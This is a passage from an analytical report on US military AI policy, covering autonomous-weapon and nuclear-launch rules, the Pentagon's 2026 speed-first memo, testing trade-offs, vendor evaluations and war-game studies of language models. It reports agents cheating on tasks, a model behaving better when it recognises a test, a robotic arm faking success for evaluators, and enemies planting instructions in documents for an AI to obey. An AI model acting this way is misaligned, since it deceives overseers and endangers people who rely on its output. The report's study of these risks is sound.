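Some Pentagon leaders read the original directive as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. The 2023 revision was meant to correct that reading with a flowchart and the advisory working group. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added no major new limits, and quoted Horowitz as saying at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

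There is little evidence that the reviews themselves are slow, because so few are publicly known. The directive could still cause delay by discouraging people from proposing weapons. It sets no deadline for reviewers, and adding one would reduce delay without removing any checks.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make a broader case for speed. They argue that indefinite caution has drawbacks because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. They are inconsistent about Russia's progress, writing first that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They recommend experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises. The directive already leaves room for this, because its definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises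 and experiments.

Bondar and Mande mainly object that the definition of an autonomous weapon is out of date. They argue that people apply it to the drone or missile, when the important choices are moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would extend the definition to any "agent", in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Under that definition, if a command program chose the targets and sent the imagined drone after them, both the program and the drone would need review.

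This would close a gap, but probably a smaller one than it appears. The directive's definition already depends on whether a system selects and engages targets, so the Pentagon could apply it to such software without rewriting it. The new wording would also leave out a program that recommends targets to a person, however little time that person has to check them. Bondar and Mande write elsewhere that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover targeting software such as Maven, but it might also cover a program that plans ammunition deliveries. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update.

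It might be better to write a separate rule for decision-support software than to change the definition of a weapon. The rule could require a review of any software that nominates targets for attack, including tests of how often its nominations are wrong and how often the people checking them notice the errors. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be outdated within six months. A rule about nominating targets would probably last longer than one about particular products, because armies will go on choosing targets whatever software they use.

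### Human decisions on nuclear use

In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under that principle, people must act before a launch can happen, and failing to stop a machine does not count as acting. This statement of policy is not a prohibition, but the Senate committee's draft bill would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

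Presidents have made broader commitments, which their successors can withdraw. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2024 framework issued under National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited uses of AI that would break that promise. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Its public text contains no replacement for the nuclear prohibition. The statement of policy in the 2025 act does not depend on either memorandum.

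After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the US and Chinese governments both reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and created no means of checking compliance.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers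 more decisions than that statement but requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

### Why the nuclear rule is not a test

The Pentagon could in principle treat nuclear launch like the imagined drone and let a machine decide once it had passed enough tests. One difficulty is that the acceptable error rate is so low. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less than once in 100,000 cases, testers need about 300,000 realistic trials without an error. All the trials would be simulations, because no country has faced a nuclear missile attack, and nobody knows how closely the simulations would resemble one. There might be no chance to correct the system after a real mistake.

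A fixed rule that a human decides also removes the temptation to reopen the question whenever a better model appears. It is easier to explain to adversaries too, since other governments can understand the promise and make it themselves, whereas a secret test score would not reassure them.

A rule against automatic nuclear launch could weaken deterrence. An automatic system could retaliate even if an attack killed a country's leaders before they could respond, and that prospect might deter the attack. This argument is fairly weak for the United States, which has a line of succession and keeps missiles on submarines that are very hard to find. It is stronger for a country with a small arsenal that an enemy could destroy in a first strike.

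A more serious objection is that the rule covers only the last step. Software might decide which sensor readings look like missiles, estimate where they will land and rank the possible responses. A president with perhaps ten minutes to choose could then make the decision personally but base it on a software error. In the Tornado shootdown, for example, a person decided to fire after seeing a false missile symbol on the screen. The Senate committee's bill would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would, according to Liang.

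The objection shows that the rule is incomplete, but the human decision is still worth keeping. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. His judgment was valuable because he had time to doubt the system and reasons to doubt it that came from outside it. The launch rule would therefore be better if it also gave decision-makers at least one source of warning that has not passed through the same AI.

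Banning AI from early warning altogether could make matters worse, because good software might filter out false alarms that would confuse a person. Testing is also more useful for early warning than for the launch decision, because engineers can run warning software on recordings of past false alarms and real missile tests and measure how often it gets them wrong. They would still have to guess how it would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it.

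## The Pentagon's January 2026 order to put speed first

The rules for autonomous weapons and nuclear launch slow decisions down so that somebody can check them. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memo under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War (2026), in which he wrote that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins". He told Pentagon staff that they must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

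AI researchers use "alignment" for the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he was willing to field models that sometimes pursue something else. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to mean consistent with policy, so he may have meant that offices don't all have to agree before anyone acts. He gives no estimate of either risk, so his comparison of the two is a judgement.

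### What Hegseth ordered

Under the best-known instruction, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must set up arrangements with vendors that enable "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". This is looser than the requirement to adopt frontier models that Kane and Chaudhry describe, because no commander has to use each new model. It still puts pressure on purchasing, since Hegseth made fast delivery a primary criterion for choosing models. His only other primary criterion was objectivity, by which he mainly meant answers free of ideological "tuning". A vendor could do well on both without showing that its model can identify a vehicle in a drone video.

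The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification, security accreditation, contracting and hiring. Three days later he told an audience at SpaceX that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

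The board's power is broad because many safeguards against bad military AI, including the 2024 manual on testing AI and Directive 3000.09, are policy, not law. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive its senior reviews, and Hegseth did not explain how that limit fits with the board's authority. The board cannot waive the law of war or the Pentagon's duty to notify Congress when it waives those reviews.

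The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, sets up the board. He also receives monthly reports on how quickly the priority projects are moving, and he is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. He is therefore responsible for speed and also has a say in which checks to drop. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or report what happened after it granted them.

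Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show the rest of the Pentagon how to work faster. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant applies AI to deterrence. The last two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are for office work.

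Each project has a single leader and must report on "deployment velocity" and cycle time. The AI office must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those figures. "Mission impact" could include accuracy, but Hegseth did not ask for an error rate. Commanders have a further incentive to use AI, because officials will review the funding of exercises that do not meaningfully include it.

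In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight advised contractors to expect less time for testing and authorisation but still strict cybersecurity standards. Defence experts welcomed much of the plan. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, liked that it treats AI like electricity, as a basic technology that belongs in many systems. But he wanted to know how the military would check the accuracy and judgement of the AI it adopts, which the strategy does not address, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

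### GenAI.mil and the July demonstrations

Adoption grew quickly. About 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. Michael put the number at 1.5 million by June, roughly 43% of the workforce (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). That week another official gave a weekly figure of more than 2 million users (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Mazol's total may have been out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number in early July.

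These figures show that people want the tools, but they are weak evidence of how good the work is. Michael said AI could cut the staff time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Another official called one AI-assisted report the best his team had written in five years. Both men were promoting the technology, and Rogelberg notes that the quality of the output remains unproven. A bad paragraph in a report to Congress is fairly easy to find and correct. But Mazol said the Pentagon will also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, where some of the work is closer to combat.

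New vendors arrived much more slowly than Hegseth wanted. In January he promised Grok on the portal "later this month". OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for it on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and by mid-June that was expected in early July, according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT both arrived at the end of August. These delays show that an order from the secretary could not remove every cause of delay. They do not show how quickly the portal gets a new version of Gemini, because connecting a new company to a military network is harder than updating a model already on it. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there is too little computing capacity to run it.

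The memo gave the seven projects until 9 July to demonstrate their work with the units that would use it. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and said nothing about the projects' status. The second claim is too strong, because officials had published user figures for GenAI.mil, and on 25 June the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network with three regional commands, in the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. But a launch announcement is weak evidence of a successful demonstration, and other projects seem to have been further behind. Swarm Forge was still asking companies for proposals in March, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

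Agent Network is the project that most needs a demonstration. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the project's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. If Agent Network only recommends targets, it is decision support and does not need the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09. Its safety would then depend on testing, which the board can waive, and on the person who reads the options.

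### The argument for speed

The best argument for Hegseth's order is that delay also kills people, and nobody counts the deaths it causes. Officials may face an investigation if they approve a faulty tool, but they rarely hear from the soldiers who needed a good tool they held up for a year. The soldiers killed at Dhahran in 1991 might have lived if the patch for the Patriot battery's timing error had arrived sooner.

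Some AI tools have already helped troops. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, told Congress that his staff used AI during the Iran war to convert top-secret intelligence to the lower "secret" classification within seconds so that drone operators could receive it. A study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that an Army corps using AI could direct artillery as efficiently as the best recent American unit, with 2,000 fewer people. Both examples appear in SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution*. Delaying either tool by a year would have deprived the military of a real benefit.

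Enemies are also adopting the technology. Stassis (2026) reports in *US military must adapt as formations will be ‘hunted’ by autonomous systems* that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that autonomous systems will hunt American formations. To learn to survive such attacks, units need to practise with their own drones and software before a war starts.

Security approvals, which can take more than a year, are also too slow for software that changes every few months. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which none of the Pentagon decision-makers reported getting approval in under six months. If newer models make fewer mistakes, as Hegseth assumes, the delay leaves troops with less reliable models, making the troops less safe as well as less capable.

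Finally, thousands of soldiers will try things that no tester thought of, and engineers can fix the problems soldiers find. Hegseth wants feedback "within days not years". Organisations also need time to adapt how they work to a new tool, and they can only start once they have it.

This last argument depends on users noticing the errors, which is much easier in office work than in targeting. Early use can also lead people to distrust a system. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will then bypass it, so skipping the tests could slow adoption.

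Experience with conventional weapons is another reason for doubt. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that almost half the programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for buying equipment began with immature technology, which slowed their progress to the next stage. The comparison is imperfect, because commercial AI is usually a working product when the Pentagon buys it. It applies more to Agent Network than to a chatbot, because developers are still working out what military agents can do.

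### How good the evidence of a race is

Hegseth's argument relies heavily on competition with rivals, but the public part of his memo does not name China or describe what any rival has fielded. He writes that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. President Trump was blunter in May, when he called off the signing of an order on AI and said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody." A country that is ahead can take a month for testing more easily than one that is behind, though it may still need to hurry because software spreads quickly and a lead can shrink.

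China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. This clearly shows the government's ambition, but not how many Chinese units have useful AI or how well it works.

Some of the better evidence about the AI race may be secret. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, mentioned a classified briefing on the race (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, 2026). Officials may therefore have good reasons for urgency that they cannot publish. But the public cannot weigh those reasons, and the fact that a briefing exists does not show who is ahead.

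The Reagan Foundation (2026) warns in its report card on the American defence innovation base that China continues to outproduce the United States. This production gap matters a great deal for drones, which armies lose in large numbers, but is much less relevant to how soon a headquarters should get the latest chatbot.

The race is therefore plausible, but the public evidence does not support the same urgency for all military AI. The case for urgency is strongest for drones and defences against them, where Ukraine and Russia have been adapting to each other in combat for years. There is little public evidence that a rival would gain much if the United States delayed using language models in targeting by a few weeks. Kane and Chaudhry add that the advantage goes to the military that uses a technology most widely, not the one that fields the most advanced version first. If they are right, a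 30-day target for new models is the wrong target, because it measures speed rather than how widely the military uses them.

Graham reports that Stanley has called slowing AI development "unilateral disarmament". That is a reasonable objection to stopping work while rivals continue, but a poor one to testing a finished model, because a force still has its existing weapons and software during a three-week test.

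### Caution from commanders

Some of the officers who would use these systems take a more cautious position than the one in the memo. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida in May that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force. He said he could imagine AI choosing targets one day, but people would first need to be confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend", SecurityWeek reported.

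Bradley did not oppose AI, and his condition is compatible with moving fairly fast. He asked for something close to a capability evaluation, since confidence in where a weapon will strike has to come from evidence about its errors. Hegseth's speed metrics cannot provide that evidence. Bradley's senior enlisted adviser and his head of acquisition spoke mostly of using AI for paperwork and other routine tasks, where errors matter less.

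An unnamed Pentagon official, asked about Bradley's remarks, instead described the priority as helping troops identify and strike targets more quickly. Helen Toner, interim head of the Georgetown centre, thought both descriptions were true. She also said the American military is more cautious than the public thinks, because commanders want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths as well as to win. This is some reassurance that officers will not use every tool they receive, but their caution helps only if they can tell which tools are unreliable, which the Patriot crews of 2003 could not do.

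Technical staff have raised more specific concerns. At the conference that MeriTalk covered, Randall Sharo, chief technology officer of the Navy's cyber command, expected some users to "cede responsibility to the model" and others to refuse to use it. Gaurang Dave, his counterpart at Marine Corps Systems Command, said that authorisation is "not a finish line" because AI keeps changing and often arrives as a black box. He wanted monitoring to continue after a system is in use. Continued monitoring would suit a fast schedule better than one long review at the start, but it requires staff, and the Pentagon cut back its independent testing office in 2025.

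### When a test is worth the delay

A calculation can show when Hegseth's comparison of risks is right. Suppose a system will be useful for T months and is worth b a month. Each month it may cause a serious loss, L, with probability p₀ if nobody has tested it and p₁ if testers have found and fixed some of its faults. Testing takes d months, during which nobody can use the system.

Without a test, the expected value is T(b − p₀L). With one it is (T − d)(b − p₁L), because the system is safer but in use for less time. Testing is therefore worthwhile if

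(T − d)(p₀ − p₁)L > d(b − p₀L).

The left side is the harm that testing prevents, and the right side is the net benefit lost by waiting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system's monthly benefit (b) is 10, the loss from a failure (L) is 200, and the monthly chance of failure is 2% without testing (p₀) and 1% with it (p₁). After expected losses, an untested system is worth 6 a month and a tested one is worth 8. If the system is useful for 12 months and the test takes one, testing prevents 22 in expected harm and the delay forgoes 6 in benefit, so testing is worthwhile. If the system is useful for only three months and the test takes two, testing prevents 2 and the delay forgoes 12, so testing is not worthwhile.

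| Invented case | Total value if fielded at once | Total value if tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for 12 months, one-month test | 72 | 88 |
| Useful for 3 months, two-month test | 18 | 8 |
| Useful for 3 months, two-week test | 18 | 20 |
| Useful for 3 months, two-month test, older tested model in use meanwhile | 18 | 22 |

With these numbers, a test is worthwhile only if the system's useful life is more than four times as long as the test. A year-long test would make sense only for a system with a useful life of more than four years. Hegseth is therefore right that procedures designed for aircraft and ships can do more harm than good when applied to a model that its maker replaces every three months.

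But the two-month test comes out worse partly because the calculation assumes that troops have nothing to use while they wait. That is often false for a model update. Suppose they already have an older, tested model worth 9 a month instead of 10, with the same 1% risk as a tested new one. If they keep using it during the two-month test, the total is 22, compared with 18 for fielding the new model at once. Frequent replacement is then no longer a reason to skip tests. If a new model came out every three months and each test took two, the force would always have a tested model between two and five months old. Hegseth rules out this arrangement in his memo, where he insists that the Pentagon cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

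The other option is to shorten the tests. Cutting the test from two months to two weeks makes testing worthwhile even for a system that is useful for only three months and has no older model to fall back on. Much of the work in testing a targeting model is collecting realistic images and establishing what they show. Testers could do that once and then run each new version through the same material in days, adding fresh cases so that developers cannot tune a model to the test. Spending on test data would therefore improve speed as well as safety. But a quick test must still find faults. If the two-week test cut the monthly risk only from 2% to 1.8%, the total would be 16, and skipping the test would be better.

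Raising b accounts for the race, since a tool is worth more when an enemy has one too. If b doubles to 20, the system's useful life must be more than nine times as long as the test for the test to be worthwhile. A one-month test would still be worthwhile for a system useful for a year, so even a fairly intense race does not justify dropping every test.

Learning through use changes the result more. If soldiers find the same faults in their first month that testers would have found, and engineers fix them, fielding at once is worth 94 over 12 months, compared with 88 for testing first. This is a good reason to give people chatbots for office work quickly. It does not apply to targeting, where errors can stay hidden and the risk from an untested system may never fall.

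The calculation also depends on whose losses count. Suppose half of L falls on foreign civilians and the people deciding ignore it. If the system is useful for six months and the test takes one, they would count 5 in prevented harm against 8 in lost benefit, and skip the test. If they counted everyone's losses, the figures would be 10 and 6, and the test would be worth doing. Officials in Washington can make the same mistake in reverse if they delay a tool and ignore the harm to soldiers elsewhere. Losses can also fall on a leader's successor. A newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2026) notes, in a discussion of maintenance and support, that leaders often get credit for fast delivery, while the costs emerge years later under someone else. The incentive would be similar for a model with undiscovered faults.

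If L were 2,000 instead of 200, even the tested system would have an expected loss of 20 a month, twice what it is worth, and nobody should field it. The monthly risk would have to fall below 0.5%. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 600 months of realistic use without a serious failure, such as 600 units each using the system for a month. This kind of comparison fails for a mistake that could start or widen a war, because nobody can put a sensible limit on L, so restricting what the system may do is a better safeguard than a longer test.

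## Commercial AI models in military work and the limits of vendor testing

Hegseth's January order calls for the latest commercial models to be available within 30 days of release. A month leaves little time for military tests, so most of the evidence about a new model will come from the laboratory that built it. Suppose an intelligence officer wants a model to read 400 overnight reports and list the likely positions of enemy air-defence units. She needs to know how often it will be wrong on reports like these and whether her staff would notice its mistakes.

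### What laboratories test

Laboratories test mainly for general ability and for the risk that a model will help someone do serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes tests of how well Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 42.4% on one benchmark and 100% on another, where an earlier model scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen those flaws before, so it also built a test from flaws of the previous three months.

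This testing is careful and helps a company decide what safeguards a public release needs, but it doesn't help the intelligence officer much, because her task is reading reports. The vendor's contract may limit what she can do with the model, but she can't learn from it how accurate the model is.

The laboratory also chooses the tests, decides what counts as a pass and usually decides when the model is ready. A test that matters to the officer can therefore be missing even though nobody in the Pentagon waived it.

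Vendors can change test results even after publishing them. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's figures and went on changing others after launch. Such corrections can be innocent, but an office that picks a model within a month of its launch may rely on numbers that the company later replaces.

### How often models give false answers

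Some of the most useful figures come from outside the laboratories. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how often they guess when they do not know a fact. The original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier and later scores are not comparable.

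Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a false answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In November 2026, the company reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

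Each rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, so Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59% will answer about 24 of the other 40 falsely and decline the rest, so about 28% of the answers it gives are false. A model with a rate of 4% will give fewer than two false answers, or about 3% of the answers it gives. Although both models answer the same number of questions correctly, the first is far more dangerous to someone who cannot check its answers.

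Overall rankings can hide this difference. Astra came second in the company's general index and in the share of questions it answered correctly. A buyer following Hegseth's two primary criteria, fast delivery and objectivity, would have no particular reason to look at the hallucination rate. But if a model invents a position for the officer's list instead of leaving a blank, the result might be a strike rather than another reconnaissance flight.

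The test is only a rough guide to her task because it measures what a model remembers, while she would give the model reports to read. A model that rarely guesses at facts could still misread a report or merge two units into one. The company also ran the Google models at a high effort setting and the others at their maximum, so small differences in their scores mean little. But the gap between 4% and 59% is large enough to justify testing candidates for guessing before choosing one.

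### What military use adds

The officer's reports are classified, so most people who build commercial models cannot see them. A vendor can test its model on news articles and invented reports, but it cannot easily find out how the model handles an army's abbreviations, half-finished translations and sources of varying honesty.

A military user may also lose access to the model she tested. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. The largest models run in data centres, so a unit cut off by jamming would need a smaller model on its own computers. Tests of the large model would not show how often the smaller one is wrong.

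The enemy will have written some of the material that a military AI model reads. False radio traffic can fool people too, but language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and data as text. Someone could plant a sentence in a document telling any AI that reads it not to mention a certain military unit. Vendors test for planted instructions in web pages and e-mails, where the attacker is usually a criminal trying many targets. An intelligence service could concentrate on one headquarters, and if that headquarters uses a commercial model, the service can buy access to the same model and practice its attack beforehand.

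Longer tasks create more opportunities for error. An agent might translate each report, extract a location, look it up on a map, compare it with a database and write the list. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete all 20 correctly only about 67% of the time, assuming errors are independent. A person who checks the work halfway through can catch some errors, but the check slows the task down.

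Agents also sometimes cheat by satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. In July, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited two sets of tests (CNAS 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. If the officer told an agent to confirm each position from two sources, it might cite two copies of the same report, and her list would look complete even though a second source was missing.

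Unlike a programmer, who can run code to see whether it works, an officer cannot check an AI's output by driving to the position and looking. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends testing people and AI together. It describes a Pentagon research programme on air combat in which expert pilots often overrode an AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Testing the AI alone would have missed that problem, and would also miss the opposite one, where staff approve everything.

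### How little of the research is about defence

Public research does not fill these gaps. For *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, CSIS searched a large repository of research papers and found that the number of studies benchmarking language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. ARMOR 2025, the 519-question benchmark on the law of war, is one of the exceptions.

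The 2% figure sounds worse than it is. If it holds for 2025, it amounts to about 160 studies, which would be plenty if they were good. A simple search also misses classified work. A more serious problem is that most benchmarks use clean data and unambiguous questions, so adding more of them would still measure the wrong thing.

CSIS recommends uplift studies, which compare how people do the same task with and without AI. The officer could give last month's reports to two groups of analysts, only one of which has the model, and compare their lists with what the army later learned. She would find out how much time the model saves and how many errors its users miss. CSIS has an interest in recommending this, since it wants to lead a new set of defence benchmarks, but the method is sound and fairly cheap.

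According to a Federation of American Scientists memo, the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. The memo proposes that the Pentagon, rather than vendors, lead the testing, both before it buys a model and after troops start using it. Vendors would still have to take part. Officers would then have test results from someone who is not selling the model, but vendors could train their models for a common benchmark unless testers kept changing the questions.

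### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known military tests of language models are war games, in which researchers ask models to play national leaders and record how far they escalate. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

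In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

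| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position.

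The figures for all-out war make GPT-5.2 look more aggressive than it was. Payne's simulation included random accidents that replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Its own choices were still aggressive, with a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The samples are also small. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself, so a single game changes its percentage by seven points.

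GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who ran only the games without a deadline would have thought the model cautious. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because he built the deadlines into particular stories. But the result is a good reason to test decision aids under the time limits their users will face.

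*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that used single questions instead of games. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked with the Pentagon on AI testing, wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and asked eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Almost all of those were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

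Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use at random on 2% of turns would do so at least once in a little over a quarter of such games, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64%. Differences in the scenarios and letting a crisis build up over many turns presumably explain the rest of the gap between the studies. Either study alone would have given a misleading idea of the model's general behavior.

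Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often contradicted themselves. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asks only once would not see this variation. Some of it comes from the experiment, which shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation. Consistency would not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear use most often.

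Models recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). This may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias, but it means that a test in which a model advises the United States would be a poor guide to how the same model predicts an enemy's behaviour.

None of these experiments can predict how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real headquarters. Payne's players were all models, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues did make that comparison in an earlier study, in 2024, using models that are now obsolete. Payne reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

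Some war games test whether a model would start a nuclear war, a question most officers will never ask it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to their work because it uses simulated conflicts to assess legal risk and harm to civilians. The nuclear war games are still useful for finding conditions, such as deadlines, that change a model's behaviour. Testers can then include those conditions in trials of the actual system.

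### Misalignment as a reliability problem

A model can also fail because it has learned the wrong objective. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on military uses of AI, treats this misalignment as related to ordinary unreliability but distinct from it. One of its examples is a robotic arm trained with human feedback to grasp objects. The people giving feedback watched through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

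The same thing could happen to the officer's model. A model trained by rewarding summaries that analysts approve of may learn to write summaries that look rigorous, whether or not they are right. A more capable model would then produce more convincing mistakes. These mistakes are concentrated in work that nobody checks, unlike ordinary errors, which appear in tests about as often as in similar real work.

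Extra trials improve the estimate of a model's error rate when the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but if it behaves better when it recognises a test, they make the estimate more precise while leaving it too low. CNAS reports that in some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more. In this case, the vendor's own testing caught the problem.

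*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) measured a similar effect in 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied five facts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to make 32 scenarios, and ran each one ten times. He then ran everything again with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

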